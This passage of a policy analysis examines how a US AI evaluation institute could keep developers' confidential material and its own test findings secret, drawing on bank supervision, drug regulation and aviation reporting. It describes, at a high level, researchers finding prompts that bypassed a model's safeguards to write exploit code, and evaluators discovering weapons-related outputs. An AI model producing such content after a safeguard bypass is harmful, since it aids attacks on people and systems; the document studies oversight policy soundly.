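Leaving a detail such as a laboratory method out of a trial report does no harm if the company puts it in a section of the application that EMA does not publish, since reviewers can still read it there. The danger is that the company will leave out of the application entirely something the reviewers would have wanted but didn't know to ask for. EMA can refuse to recommend a drug if the evidence is incomplete, which gives companies a strong reason not to leave out too much. An AI institute that depends on voluntary cooperation could not make the same threat.

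### Did publication hurt companies?

Companies mainly feared that rivals would use copied trial reports to win approval in countries with weaker exclusivity. *Clinical Trial Data Transparency in the EU* describes this as a theoretical possibility. Neither EMA's account of its first year of publishing trial data nor the 2020 rulings identify a company that lost a market or a sale this way.

Drug companies do read their competitors' reports. EMA surveyed users of its website in 2017, and 62 percent of the 131 respondents worked in or for the drug industry, while 14 percent were academic or scientific researchers. Some industry users said they wanted to follow competitors' activities, though some of them were only checking how other companies had handled redactions. The survey was small and voluntary, so it can't show how common this was. It also can't show whether anyone gained an advantage.

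EMA reports that every company complied in the first year. That is weak evidence that publication was harmless, because a company that wants to sell a new drug across Europe usually has to apply to EMA. Companies might comply even if publication cost them money, as long as they would lose more by giving up the European market.

There is therefore little evidence of commercial harm, but nobody seems to have looked for it very hard. Such harm would be difficult to detect, since a company that designed a better trial after reading a rival's report would have no reason to announce it. A useful study might compare drugs whose reports EMA published before the suspension with similar drugs whose reports it didn't publish, and check whether competitors started related trials sooner. The study would measure only the effect of publishing clinical results after EMA had removed the information it accepted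 as confidential, and while data exclusivity was still in force.

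## Which safeguards would fit frontier AI evaluation?

| | PCII | Bank supervision | FDA drug applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary or compulsory | Voluntary | Compulsory | Compulsory for a company that wants to test or sell a drug |
| Records requests | Exempt under the program's own statute | Exempt under Exemption 8, including what examiners write | Mostly closed until approval, then partly open |
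| Civil litigation | No direct use without the submitter's consent | Qualified privilege for supervisors' opinions, not for facts | No general bar |
| Legal privilege | Survives submission | Survives submission | No special protection |
| Penalties for leaks | Up to a year in prison, for federal staff only | Up to a year in prison, but only for revealing borrowers' names or collateral | A crime for anyone to reveal manufacturing secrets |
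| Duties after a breach | Tell the submitter, with some exceptions | An unenforceable promise to tell banks within 72 hours | No specific duty to tell the company |

The Trade Secrets Act also applies to federal staff in all three systems. The duty to report a PCII leak comes from DHS's regulation and does not appear in the U.S. Code section that protects the information, so DHS could drop the duty without asking Congress.

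Like the PCII program, CAISI depends on consent, so it can't adopt rules that rely on a bank supervisor's power to demand records. But its own findings can be as sensitive as anything a developer sends, and only the bank rules give much protection to what officials write. CAISI would therefore need parts of more than one system.

### What published proposals borrow

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists four things that could keep developers from reporting safety information to governments: loss of intellectual property, damage to their reputation, legal liability, and taking these risks while competitors don't. People who worked at Google DeepMind helped write the paper, so the list probably reflects real concerns inside a developer. The paper compares AI with aviation and finance in general terms but does not examine how bank supervisors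 protect confidential information.

*Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) cites the secrecy duties of the European Union's securities regulator, whose staff may disclose what they learn about a firm only in a summary or aggregate form that doesn't identify it. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines nine auditing regimes, including those for aircraft and medical software, to determine who should audit AI. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) draws on seven regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care to determine how to make AI developers adopt better security.

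These works are mostly about who should receive information or how companies should guard it. The comparisons below with PCII, CSI and drug data are inferences from how those systems operate, not these researchers' proposals.

The executive order behind the White House framework mentions most of the safeguards in a single phrase. It makes early access conditional on suitable rules for secrecy, computer security, insider threats and intellectual property, and on limits to what officials may do with the information (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The order left the details, including safeguards for weights and trade secrets, to be settled later (Mondaq). The government has since refused to release the framework, so outsiders can't check how they were settled. An executive order can instruct officials, but it would take an act of Congress to create an Exemption 3 statute or keep evidence from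 a private litigant.

### A secrecy statute of the institute's own

A secrecy statute would mainly protect what CAISI writes itself, such as notes on which prompts made the model produce a weapons protocol. FOIA Exemption 4 already protects the developer's research figures and security diagrams fairly well. To give CAISI's own findings similar protection, Congress would have to pass a statute that covers them and cites Exemption 3 by its paragraph number.

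Three U.S. House texts from the summer of 2026 show how easily drafters can miss part of this. Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require developers of designated models to report certain events to the commerce secretary within seven days, including dangerous cyber and biological capabilities, theft of weights, and evidence that a model can greatly speed up AI research. The bill cites Exemption 3 correctly and overrides state records laws, so it would protect a report containing much of the same information as the developer's capability report and perhaps its research figures. But it would protect only information that developers submit under the bill, not CAISI's test results or diagrams that a developer volunteered for an evaluation.

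Another U.S. House of Representatives bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), by Representative Jay Obernolte, would have licensed private organizations assess the largest developers and report to a Commerce Department official. It exempts these assessments from FOIA but has three weaknesses:

- The exemption does not cover the regular summaries of risks from a developer's internal use of its models, because a different section of the bill requires those.
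- It cites FOIA as a whole and not Exemption 3's paragraph. A judge might follow such a plain instruction anyway, but a requester would have something to argue about.
- State attorneys general could ask to receive the reports, and the bill does not exempt their copies from state records laws. PCII's statute does.

The third text, an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) from Representative Bob Latta, covers only notices that developers send to antitrust authorities when they agree to delay a risky model. It requires officials to withhold the notice "without discretion", along with anything derived from it that would reveal its substance. A similar clause for CAISI would protect an analyst's memo about the developer's diagrams, but it might not protect what testers learn by using the model, because that doesn't derive from a document. The Federal Reserve's definition of CSI avoids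 this problem by covering whatever the agency "creates or obtains" in examining a bank. A CAISI statute could similarly cover whatever the institute creates or obtains in evaluating a model.

Such a statute could hide too much. Exemption 8 covers nearly anything related to an examination, and the government has already invoked the 2015 cybersecurity law to withhold its own rules for testing AI. A statute for CAISI should therefore explicitly exclude the institute's procedures and the standard terms of its agreements from confidentiality.

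### A bar on use in civil suits

The capability report would benefit most from a bar on use in civil suits, because the report could show that the developer knew of a hazard before releasing the model. PCII's statute bars direct use of a submission in civil suits, and a newer law on reporting cyber incidents has a similar rule. According to PolicyRisk, nobody can demand in discovery, or use as evidence, materials made only to prepare a cyber incident report. Moran's bill would protect the report and anything created for the "sole purpose" of preparing or submitting it. This protection would also apply in criminal cases against the developer, whereas officials can use PCII to investigate and prosecute crimes.

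Suppose an attacker uses a developer's AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues the developer. The developer's staff had written a capability report to help executives decide whether to release the model, and the developer later sent that report to the government with a cover memo. Under Moran's bill, the memo is clearly off limits to the hospital, because the developer created it only for the submission. The report is harder to classify. The developer wrote it for its own purposes, but once submitted, it is literally "a report submitted under this section". The bill preserves liability that the hospital can prove with information obtained "independently of the report", but it is unclear whether the developer's own copy counts as independent.

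PCII's regulation has the same flaw. Congress could fix it by stating that a document the developer wrote for any other purpose remains available to litigants. Developers would then have less reason to submit a damaging document just to keep it out of court.

Some developers would still object. Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose safety results may discourage rigorous testing, and the prospect of handing those results to a plaintiff could do the same. But a developer that skips tests may release a dangerous model without knowing it, and a jury may hold the missing tests against it. Nobody has measured whether these risks encourage testing more than disclosure discourages it.

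Kolt and colleagues also suggest liability safe harbors for developers that report, modeled on those in environmental and financial regulation. These would go further than a bar on evidence, because they would protect the developer from liability itself. Pistillo and Stix cite the US Environmental Protection Agency, which waives part of its penalties for companies that voluntarily disclose violations, and an EU directive that protects firms that report suspected money laundering in good faith. Neither is much of a precedent for denying compensation to the hospital, because the agency gives up only its own penalties, and a bank that reports a suspicious customer is usually not the one that caused the harm.

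CAISI's findings about the model need a different protection, a qualified privilege like the one bank supervisors have. If testers wrote that the model's safeguards were weak and the developer released it anyway, the hospital would have a good reason to want their assessment. The privilege would let a judge weigh the hospital's need against the harm disclosure would do to candor, and the factual results would remain available. Judges might not extend the bank privilege to an institute that tests a few models by consent, but Congress could create one for it.

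### Protection of legal privilege

The developer might attach its lawyers' memo on whether a dangerous capability exposes it to liability or whether export controls apply. Showing the memo to CAISI would normally waive privilege, so the hospital could then demand it. Only legislation can reliably prevent that waiver.

Congress could copy the bank statute almost word for word. Moran's bill has a suitable clause, which covers trade secrets as well as lawyers' advice and work product. The FRONTIER Act has no such clause, even though it would require developers to give private auditors all the records the auditors reasonably need.

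This safeguard would disadvantage outsiders the least, since the hospital couldn't have obtained the memo if the developer had kept it to itself. But developers might have their lawyers commission safety tests so that they could call the results privileged. The clause should therefore preserve existing privilege without extending it to ordinary test results. A lawyer's column on JD Supra advises banks to create a record, when supervisors interview their in-house lawyers, that the bank is not waiving privilege for other purposes. Developers' lawyers could do the same when CAISI's testers ask them questions.

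### Notice before disclosure, and after a breach

Pre-disclosure notice would help most with research figures, because officials may not realize what a rival could learn from them. The existing notice rule applies to releases under FOIA, but not to information that CAISI publishes on its own initiative, passes to another agency or shares with a foreign institute. The FDA's publication of its rejection letters shows how much this gap can matter.

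CAISI could close most of the gap without Congress. It could promise in each agreement to notify the developer several days before giving identifiable information to anyone outside an agreed list. A regulation would be harder for the next director to drop. For information that moves between agencies, Congress could follow the bank merger law, which lets antitrust agencies obtain data from bank supervisors but requires them to treat it as confidential and give the supervisor written notice before disclosing it to a third party. A version for AI should also require notice to the developer.

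Notifying the developer first could also delay an urgent warning. If the model finds a way into a common type of water pump, the manufacturer should not have to wait while the developer's lawyers consider an objection. The PCII statute lets the government issue warnings at once if it protects the source. An agreement with CAISI could include a similar exception that lets CAISI notify the developer and the manufacturer at the same time.

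Bank supervisors' 72-hour deadline for reporting a breach starts when they discover it (Federal Reserve, 2026), but even three days could be too long for a developer. A developer that hears early can cut off a stolen login within minutes and change the parts of its network that the diagrams expose. CAISI should therefore tell a developer when it first suspects a breach, even if it doesn't yet know what the intruder took. Neither House bill requires this. The FRONTIER Act would give developers 72 hours to report a theft of weights to the government, but it sets no deadline for the government to report a theft of developers' information.

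### Limits on who has access

The security diagrams and the most dangerous pages of the capability report need the tightest limits on access, because even one careless reader could do great harm. PCII's conditions for readers, such as training and a need to know, would work well for these documents, and CAISI can adopt them itself. It would need agreements with other agencies, or a statute, to bind those agencies reliably.

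Kolt and colleagues propose "differential disclosure" within government, under which developers might tell only some agencies about dangerous capabilities. For example, a biologist from another agency could see the pages on pathogens without seeing the network diagrams. Moran's bill would let the commerce secretary share reports with intelligence and law enforcement agencies, but its protections would apply to any agency that received a report. CAISI's agreements could include the same condition. The bill would also have the secretary inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs of each report, which shows how quickly the number of readers can grow.

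Pistillo and Stix suggest matching security to the danger. They would break a dangerous capability into the steps that lead up to it and protect information more strictly as a model approaches an agreed limit, classifying the most serious findings. They believe the UK institute probably marks developers' information "official-sensitive-commercial", which falls within the lowest British classification level.

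Classifying the government's findings about a model would exempt them from FOIA under Exemption 1 and bring harsher penalties for leaks. But most of the developer's engineers, who have to fix the model, could not read them. Pistillo and Stix suggest clearances for selected employees, and Mitch and colleagues suggest opening government vetting programs to developers. This could work for a small group but would slow any repair that needs more people. Marking the findings "controlled unclassified information," a milder label, would avoid this problem, but the label doesn't by itself exempt a document from FOIA, so CAISI would still need another exemption.

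### Criminal penalties

Penalties would most help protect the diagrams and the methods of misuse that work, because a dishonest insider could sell them. The Trade Secrets Act may not cover former officials, and it doesn't clearly cover dangerous findings that CAISI produced itself. PCII's penalties don't cover contractors. The drug law on manufacturing secrets is a better model because it applies to "any person".

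Congress could make it a crime for anyone who receives protected evaluation material to knowingly disclose or use it without authority, including after leaving government. Congress should define the material directly rather than rely on the law against stealing government property, since courts have doubted that a regulator's confidential plans are property. Neither House bill contains such an offense. Their penalties apply to developers, except for a FRONTIER Act provision that covers people who willfully violate an emergency order.

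A broad offense might deter officials from reporting legitimate concerns. An official who thought CAISI was ignoring a serious hazard should be able to go to the inspector general or Congress without risking prison, and the statute should say so. Employees of an institute whose directors change often might also worry that a new director would use the law against critics. The penalty would do nothing to prevent careless disclosures and little to stop foreign intelligence services.

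### Review on the developer's own systems

Keeping material at the developer would protect the security diagrams and the model itself. CAISI can provide for this in its agreements, without a new statute. The Federal Reserve and the other bank supervisors adopted a version of this safeguard for banks' most sensitive documents in July 2026.

A CAISI security specialist could read the diagrams at the developer's premises and take away only a conclusion, such as "an intruder who reached this system could not copy the weights". CAISI would then hold nothing detailed enough to help a thief. Testers could prompt the model over a secure connection while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

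Confidential information is harder to protect when evaluators have deeper access to a model. In black-box testing, they see only the model's answers. In gray-box and white-box testing, they see some or all of its internal workings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) predicts that rigorous assessment will need more of this deeper access, along with source code, training data and a developer's internal test results, but reports that such access is still very limited and at the developer's discretion. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in gray-box and white-box tests, partly because the information is so sensitive. In the nine industry cases they compared, governments were more involved in auditing where the information was sensitive and the possible harm was great, but the comparison does not show whether the audits were effective.

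Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could require auditors who check whether it follows its own safety framework to read documents on its premises, and could restrict note-taking, copying and removal. Restrictions on the licensed organizations that judge whether the framework is adequate would have to be "narrowly tailored", and those organizations would have to describe in their reports any material limit on what they could see. CAISI could adopt this disclosure rule even without legislation. If a developer refused to show it a diagram, CAISI would state that in its evaluation, so readers would know the review was partial.

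If the developer logs CAISI's prompts, it could train its next model on them, perhaps unintentionally, which would inflate later scores. CAISI also can't run classified tests on machines that the developer's uncleared employees can inspect.

Confidential computing uses special hardware to protect code, data and weights while a computer is using them. In principle, it could let CAISI test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts what would most improve AI security, and confidential computing ranked fourth in importance, as a way to protect a developer's systems. Until this kind of testing works at the scale of a frontier model, the two sides could agree that the developer will delete its record of the prompts. CAISI would have to trust the developer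 to do so or inspect its systems.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out that on-site review also takes up the developer's staff time. And if CAISI keeps no copies, Congress or a court may later find it hard to establish what its testers saw. To address this, the developer could keep a sealed copy for a fixed time. The FRONTIER Act would require developers and licensed assessors to keep unredacted reports and supporting material for at least five years.

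### Stolen weights and dangerous findings

All of these safeguards have to deal with the theft of model weights, which is harder to undo than most leaks in the older systems. If a thief steals a bank's network diagram, the bank can rebuild the network. If a rival gets a drug company's trial data, exclusivity can still keep the rival's version of the drug off the market for years. But stolen weights are a working product. The thief can copy them and remove the model's safeguards, and the developer can't remotely change or delete the stolen copies.

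So penalties, compensation and breach notices, which all come after a leak, are less useful for weights than for other secrets. CAISI would do better never to hold the weights and to see only the parts of the diagrams it needs. Gekker and colleagues also list tamper-resistant hardware for storing weights among their ten most important priorities, but that hardware would protect a developer's systems whether or not CAISI tested the model.

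Dangerous findings are a different problem because they are dangerous no matter who owns them. The older systems mostly protect the interests of a company or its supervisor. A utility can ask for its study to lose PCII protection, and a drug company can publish its own trial results. But if CAISI finds a reliable way to get a pathogen recipe from a model, publishing it would be unsafe even if the developer agreed. The developer might want to publish the method to embarrass a rival whose model has the same flaw.

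CAISI's statute would therefore need a separate ground for secrecy, based on danger to the public, that the developer could not waive. A small precedent is the law that lets NIST withhold parts of a building-failure investigation for public safety. This new ground should cover specific instructions and methods, not every finding that a model is dangerous. Otherwise officials could use it to hide embarrassing results whose release would not help anyone build a weapon.

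### Only five developers

Regulators often protect companies by publishing combined or anonymous information. The newer cyber-incident law requires the government to remove the reporting organization's identity before it shares a report with other infrastructure owners or the public, according to PolicyRisk. Removing the name can be enough when there are thousands of banks or utilities, but CAISI has agreements with only five developers, so readers may still be able to tell which one a report describes.

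Suppose five developers each tell CAISI what share of their research experiments AI agents run, and CAISI publishes the average, 60 percent. A developer whose own share is 40 percent can work out that it is behind and that the other four average 65 percent, because the five shares add up to 300, which leaves 260 for the other four. If two developers shared their figures with each other, they could calculate the average of the remaining three. A range such as "between half and three quarters" would reveal less to competitors, but also less to the public.

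Removing names from a report of a single incident does not reliably hide the developer's identity. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that readers may be able to infer a developer's identity from the evaluations it conducted. They think anonymous reports suit other developers and outside experts better than governments, which should know who reported what. The FRONTIER Act would have a Commerce Department official send Congress and the president "anonymized and aggregated" information about safety incidents every year. But if only one developer had released a major model in the month of an incident, many readers could guess which developer was involved.

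CAISI can still share a technical lesson, such as a new way of getting past safeguards, without saying whose model it tested. It should not promise anonymity for anything more specific. Under Kolt and colleagues' principle of reciprocity, only developers that contribute safety information receive it from others. This would also reduce the number of readers, but the remaining readers would be the rivals a developer worries about most.

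### Models that change within months

Drug and bank secrets often stay useful for years, and the procedures for protecting them are correspondingly slow. EMA's timetable for agreeing on redactions lasts 84 days, whereas the White House framework gives the government at most 30 days with a model before trusted partners get it. If CAISI had to approve each document before protecting it, it might still be reviewing documents when the test ended.

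PCII's rule is better here because protection begins when the office receives a submission. CAISI could also agree in advance that certain categories, such as network diagrams and raw test logs, always qualify. Testers could then ask follow-up questions without anyone having to file a form for each answer.

PCII protection has no expiry date, which suits AI badly. Figures on how much AI sped up a developer's research two years ago will probably be little use to a rival, and old diagrams may describe a network that no longer exists. Protection for commercial information could lapse after two or three years unless the developer showed that the information still mattered. But some methods of defeating safeguards work on later models too, and a pathogen recipe doesn't go out of date. Those findings should stay protected until someone reviews them and concludes they are harmless. A single period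 for everything, such as the five years for CRADA results, would be too long for the research figures and too short for the pathogen recipe.

### Evaluators who join a rival

CAISI's testers learn things that no document contains, such as which training methods seem to work or which line of research a developer has abandoned. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* warns that evaluators who work with several companies could unintentionally pass on this kind of tacit knowledge. It suggests nondisclosure agreements and clear rules of engagement, among other safeguards. These protect files better than know-how, because a developer could rarely prove that a rival's new idea came from a former tester and not from the rival's own staff.

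The employment restriction on bank examiners would only partly address AI developers' concerns. For a year after leaving government, some senior examiners may not work for a bank they recently supervised. The rule is meant to stop examiners from going easy on a future employer, whereas a developer worries that a tester will join a competitor. Because there are so few developers, a tester who wants to stay in the field may have little choice but to work for a rival of a company whose model they tested.

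Congress could extend the waiting period to every developer that competes with one the tester evaluated. But few AI specialists would accept a government salary if they then had to spend a year outside the industry, and CAISI has a small budget to attract them. CAISI could instead limit what each person learns. Most testers do not need the research figures, so it could restrict access to a few permanent officials who accept a longer waiting period. It could also assign separate teams to competing developers, though that would make it harder for staff to notice that two models share a weakness.

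## Should regulators be able to act on what a developer confides?

Even if nothing leaked, the government could use what a developer tells CAISI against that developer. Agencies generally can't use PCII to regulate the company that submitted it, because the program depends on companies volunteering information. Bank supervisors, by contrast, can demand records and collect them to act on them, and the FDA uses a company's data to decide whether it may sell its drug. CAISI also depends on companies volunteering information, but it has no restriction like PCII's, and it belongs to the same department as the export-control bureau that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026.

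### Candor and early warning

Suppose a developer discovers, two weeks before a release, that a sequence of prompts gets its model to write working attacks on hospital networks. If the developer tells CAISI, testers can check the fix and other agencies can warn hospitals. But officials might use the report to delay the release while competitors carry on. A promise that regulators won't use the report removes that reason to keep quiet.

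Whether a promise not to order repairs does more good than harm depends largely on how often officials can persuade developers to fix the problems they confide. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers find ten problems in a year that they would rather not fix before release. If officials can order a repair of anything they hear about, developers might report four problems, and all four get fixed. If officials can only ask, developers might report nine, and the promise leads to more repairs only if officials persuade them to fix at least five. Even when persuasion fails, officials learn of more problems early and can warn the people at risk. Nobody has real figures for how many problems developers would report or fix under either rule.

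A promise not to act on what companies confide may not be enough to make them talk. PCII made such a promise but attracted few submissions in its first two years. Developers have let CAISI test their models without one, although they may have held back whatever seemed most likely to cause a delay.

### How confiding a hazard could block action on it

PCII's rules let a regulator act on facts it finds for itself, and an inspector can often find them at a water plant. But before a release, only the developer and its invited testers can examine a model. If the developer confided the hospital attacks under a rule like PCII's, the government might have no way to establish the same facts independently until the model was public, which would be too late to delay the release.

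The two sides could also argue about whether the government's evidence was independent. Congress gave Oliver North, a White House aide, limited immunity for his testimony about secret arms sales to Iran. Prosecutors took care to build their case without it, but in 1990 the federal appeals court in Washington set aside his convictions because the televised testimony might have influenced witnesses. If a use restriction covered everything derived from a developer's report, a similar problem could arise whenever one official read the report and a colleague later tested the same weakness.

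An airline once nearly avoided a fine for a continuing violation because it had reported itself. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) forgoes fines for companies that report their own violations, provided that they stop the violation at once and fix its cause. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines reported that it had missed mandatory inspections for cracks on 46 jets. An FAA supervisor accepted the report even though the airline kept flying the planes, on 1,451 more flights by the agency's count. Six of the jets had cracks. After two inspectors took the matter outside the agency, the FAA sought a $10.2 million fine and settled for $7.5 million. The program's rules didn't allow the supervisor to accept the report while the violation continued, so the failure lay mostly with the officials who applied them. But the supervisor could treat a continuing danger as a closed case because the airline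 had reported it.

### What pilots tell NASA

Aviation also has an older program that gives individuals limited immunity. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew misunderstood what their clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had nearly hit the same mountain and had told their company, but the warning did not reach other airlines. The FAA set up a reporting program the next year. Pilots were reluctant to describe their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began receiving the reports instead.

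Suppose a pilot accidentally descends below her assigned altitude:

1. She sends NASA a report within ten days.
2. NASA's analysts read it and may call her with questions. They then remove her name and return the part of the form that identifies her, stamped with the date.
3. NASA adds the anonymous report to a public database. If it describes a hazard, such as a confusing chart, NASA alerts whoever can fix it.
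4. If the FAA learns of the error from radar, it can still find that she broke the rules and put that on her record. But she can produce the stamped slip, and the FAA then imposes no fine or suspension.

Section 91.25 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations separately bars the FAA from using the report, or information derived from it, in an enforcement action.

The immunity covers only inadvertent violations that don't reveal a lack of competence, by people with no other violation in the past five years. It does not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports of those to the authorities with the names attached. In *Ferguson v. National Transportation Safety Board* (1982), a captain who had landed a passenger jet at the wrong Wyoming airport tried to use his report to NASA to avoid a suspension. He lost because the appeals court held that reckless conduct is not inadvertent.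 The court explained that a person who turns suddenly and spills a cup of coffee acts inadvertently, but one who leaves the cup on the edge of a table does not.

NASA has received more than two million reports, which shows that many people will describe their mistakes to a body that can't punish them. The reports don't measure how common a hazard is, because pilots choose what to report, and many report mainly to get the immunity.

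A developer that finds an unexpected flaw after a release and reports it within days is much like the pilot. A developer that reports the hospital attacks and then releases the model anyway is more like the person who leaves the cup on the edge of the table. Immunity on NASA's terms would protect the first developer but not the second, which seems right. NASA's anonymity would be harder to copy with only five developers. The FAA's restriction applies only to punishing the person who reports, so the agency can still change a dangerous procedure.

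### Why did Anthropic withdraw two models?

In June 2026, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the government forced it to withdraw both models. Anthropic had let the government test its safeguards, so the episode seems at first to show that developers need a restriction on how regulators use what they confide. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

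| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models |
| June 11 | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raises concerns with the White House |
| June 12 | Officials ask Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, then impose export controls on both models |
| June 26 | The government lets a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls |
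| July 1 | Anthropic restores access |

The immediate trigger was a report by researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. They had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said the company was answering a request from the administration for feedback.

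*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites an Anthropic source who said the government called at 1 p.m. on June 12 and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The formal letter came at about 5:30, and users lost access to Fable by about 10. Protect Democracy's complaint places the suspension within 90 minutes of the directive, which seems inconsistent with these times. The letter barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it cut everyone off.

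Officials had also been worried about Chinese access to Mythos. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access. A source close to Anthropic said that the entity was a global telecom company, and that Anthropic had revoked its access without being threatened. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also connects the controls to China.

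None of these accounts cites CAISI's tests, or anything Anthropic confided during them, as a reason for the withdrawal. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that the letter did not specify the national security concern, so test results may have had some influence. But the US government and the UK AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, and no tester had found a way to bypass them broadly.

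As part of the models' return, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The published evidence therefore suggests that the evaluation helped the developer.

Anthropic argued that the bypass had revealed nothing special, because every other model it tested on the same task could write the same demonstration, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the government has published no technical case against it. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an official gave a different reason, saying the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems. If so, an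 earlier warning might have made the withdrawal unnecessary, although suspending one model would do little to protect those systems if several others could find the same flaws.

A restriction on using what developers submit would not have prevented the withdrawal, because the evidence came from Amazon. A rule like PCII's, which depends on the submitter's consent, would have let Amazon decide whether the government could use the report against Anthropic. That makes little sense when one company reports on another's product. Requiring the government to show the developer the evidence promptly would be more useful. When the letter arrived, the government had described the bypass to Anthropic only verbally, and Anthropic had to work out which report was behind the decision.

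### Is testing still voluntary?

The Commerce Department imposed the controls on Anthropic ten days after the president signed an order that disclaimed any licensing system. On June 26 OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company to release the model broadly.

Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the national security site Lawfare. He had made the argument more fully in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, for the Center for American Progress. He argues that OpenAI may have agreed voluntarily, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation on the other side of American politics, had already reached much the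 same conclusion on the day OpenAI limited its model.

"Licensing" fairly describes how these two companies had to behave that month, but an ordinary licensing system has published criteria, deadlines and a way to appeal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls this episode "the worst version" of licensing because it was arbitrary and came after the release. Conner fears that an administration could use such power to reward friends and punish enemies, and he points to Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, denied that the two disputes were connected, according to Fortune (2026). Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

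The legal basis is also uncertain. Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop any mandatory permit system that no statute authorized. Export controls have a statute, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that it covers this case. The rules treat the "release" of technology to a foreign national as an export. Fable's users get answers but never see the model's weights or code, and the bureau has previously said that potential access to a technology is not a release. The department could reply that a foreign laboratory might copy the model's abilities by training its own model on enough of those answers. However, the rules exempt software in machine-readable form, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it.

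Anthropic complied without waiting for a court to decide. A different party sued on June 23. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from challenge under the Administrative Procedure Act, so a lawsuit might not have restored access quickly.

The case for a use restriction assumes that a developer can stay silent, but a developer that fears for its next release may not feel free to. Such a developer faces some of the pressure that banks face, without the laws that protect what banks hand over. In the post announcing that its models would return, Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to powerful new models and their safeguards, and quick notice of significant bypasses. The company had just lost its two newest models for almost three weeks, so the promise doesn't show that developers will confide freely without a restriction.

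### Less than a full restriction

Congress could protect a developer's report but let officials act on the same facts if they get them another way. For a model that is already public, this would work much as PCII does. For an unreleased model, an agency would need the power to demand the facts from the developer, which CAISI lacks. If Congress granted that power, developers might reasonably see little benefit in volunteering the information.

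It could instead bar penalties but allow emergency action. A developer that promptly reported the hospital attacks would face no fine for having created the problem, but officials could still delay the release until someone fixed the problem. A delay may cost a developer far more than a fine, however, so it could still have a reason to keep quiet. Strict limits on delays would help. For example, officials might have to give written reasons for an order, which would expire after 14 days unless a judge approved an extension. Conner wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Anthropic has the most recent reason to want a complete ban on such action, but it too says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a clear statutory process.

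A third design would separate testing from enforcement, as NASA and the FAA do. CAISI and the export-control bureau both answer to the commerce secretary, who signed the letter to Anthropic, so a developer has little reason to rely on an informal separation between them. Congress could move the institute out of the Commerce Department or forbid it to pass on identifiable findings except in defined cases. The exceptions would have to cover serious and imminent danger, or testers might know about the hospital attacks and be unable to alert anyone who could stop them.

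The right rule also depends on what the developer shares. Regulators seldom need to know how much AI speeds up a developer's research to deal with an urgent danger, so strictly restricting their use of those figures would do little harm. Security diagrams are a harder case. Barring penalties would encourage developers to be honest about weak points, but officials should be able to step in if a foreign intelligence service is about to steal the model's weights. A complete restriction is very hard to justify for dangerous capabilities in an unreleased model, because the government may have no other way to learn about them in time.

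### Supervising developers like banks

Another approach is to require supervision instead of relying on developers to volunteer. Wills argues for something close to bank supervision in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, an essay published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization. A law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer accepted supervision. Officials could then read internal documents, sit in on meetings and interview staff. At first they might mostly spread good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a license.

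Wills thinks this suits AI because the technology changes faster than anyone can write detailed rules, and many of the most serious risks are still speculative. Supervisors could learn about the industry before deciding what to require. They would also see models that a developer uses only internally, which tests tied to a public release can miss. He argues that companies would have a reason to be candid even though the supervisor may act on what they say, because those that are open can expect lighter oversight.

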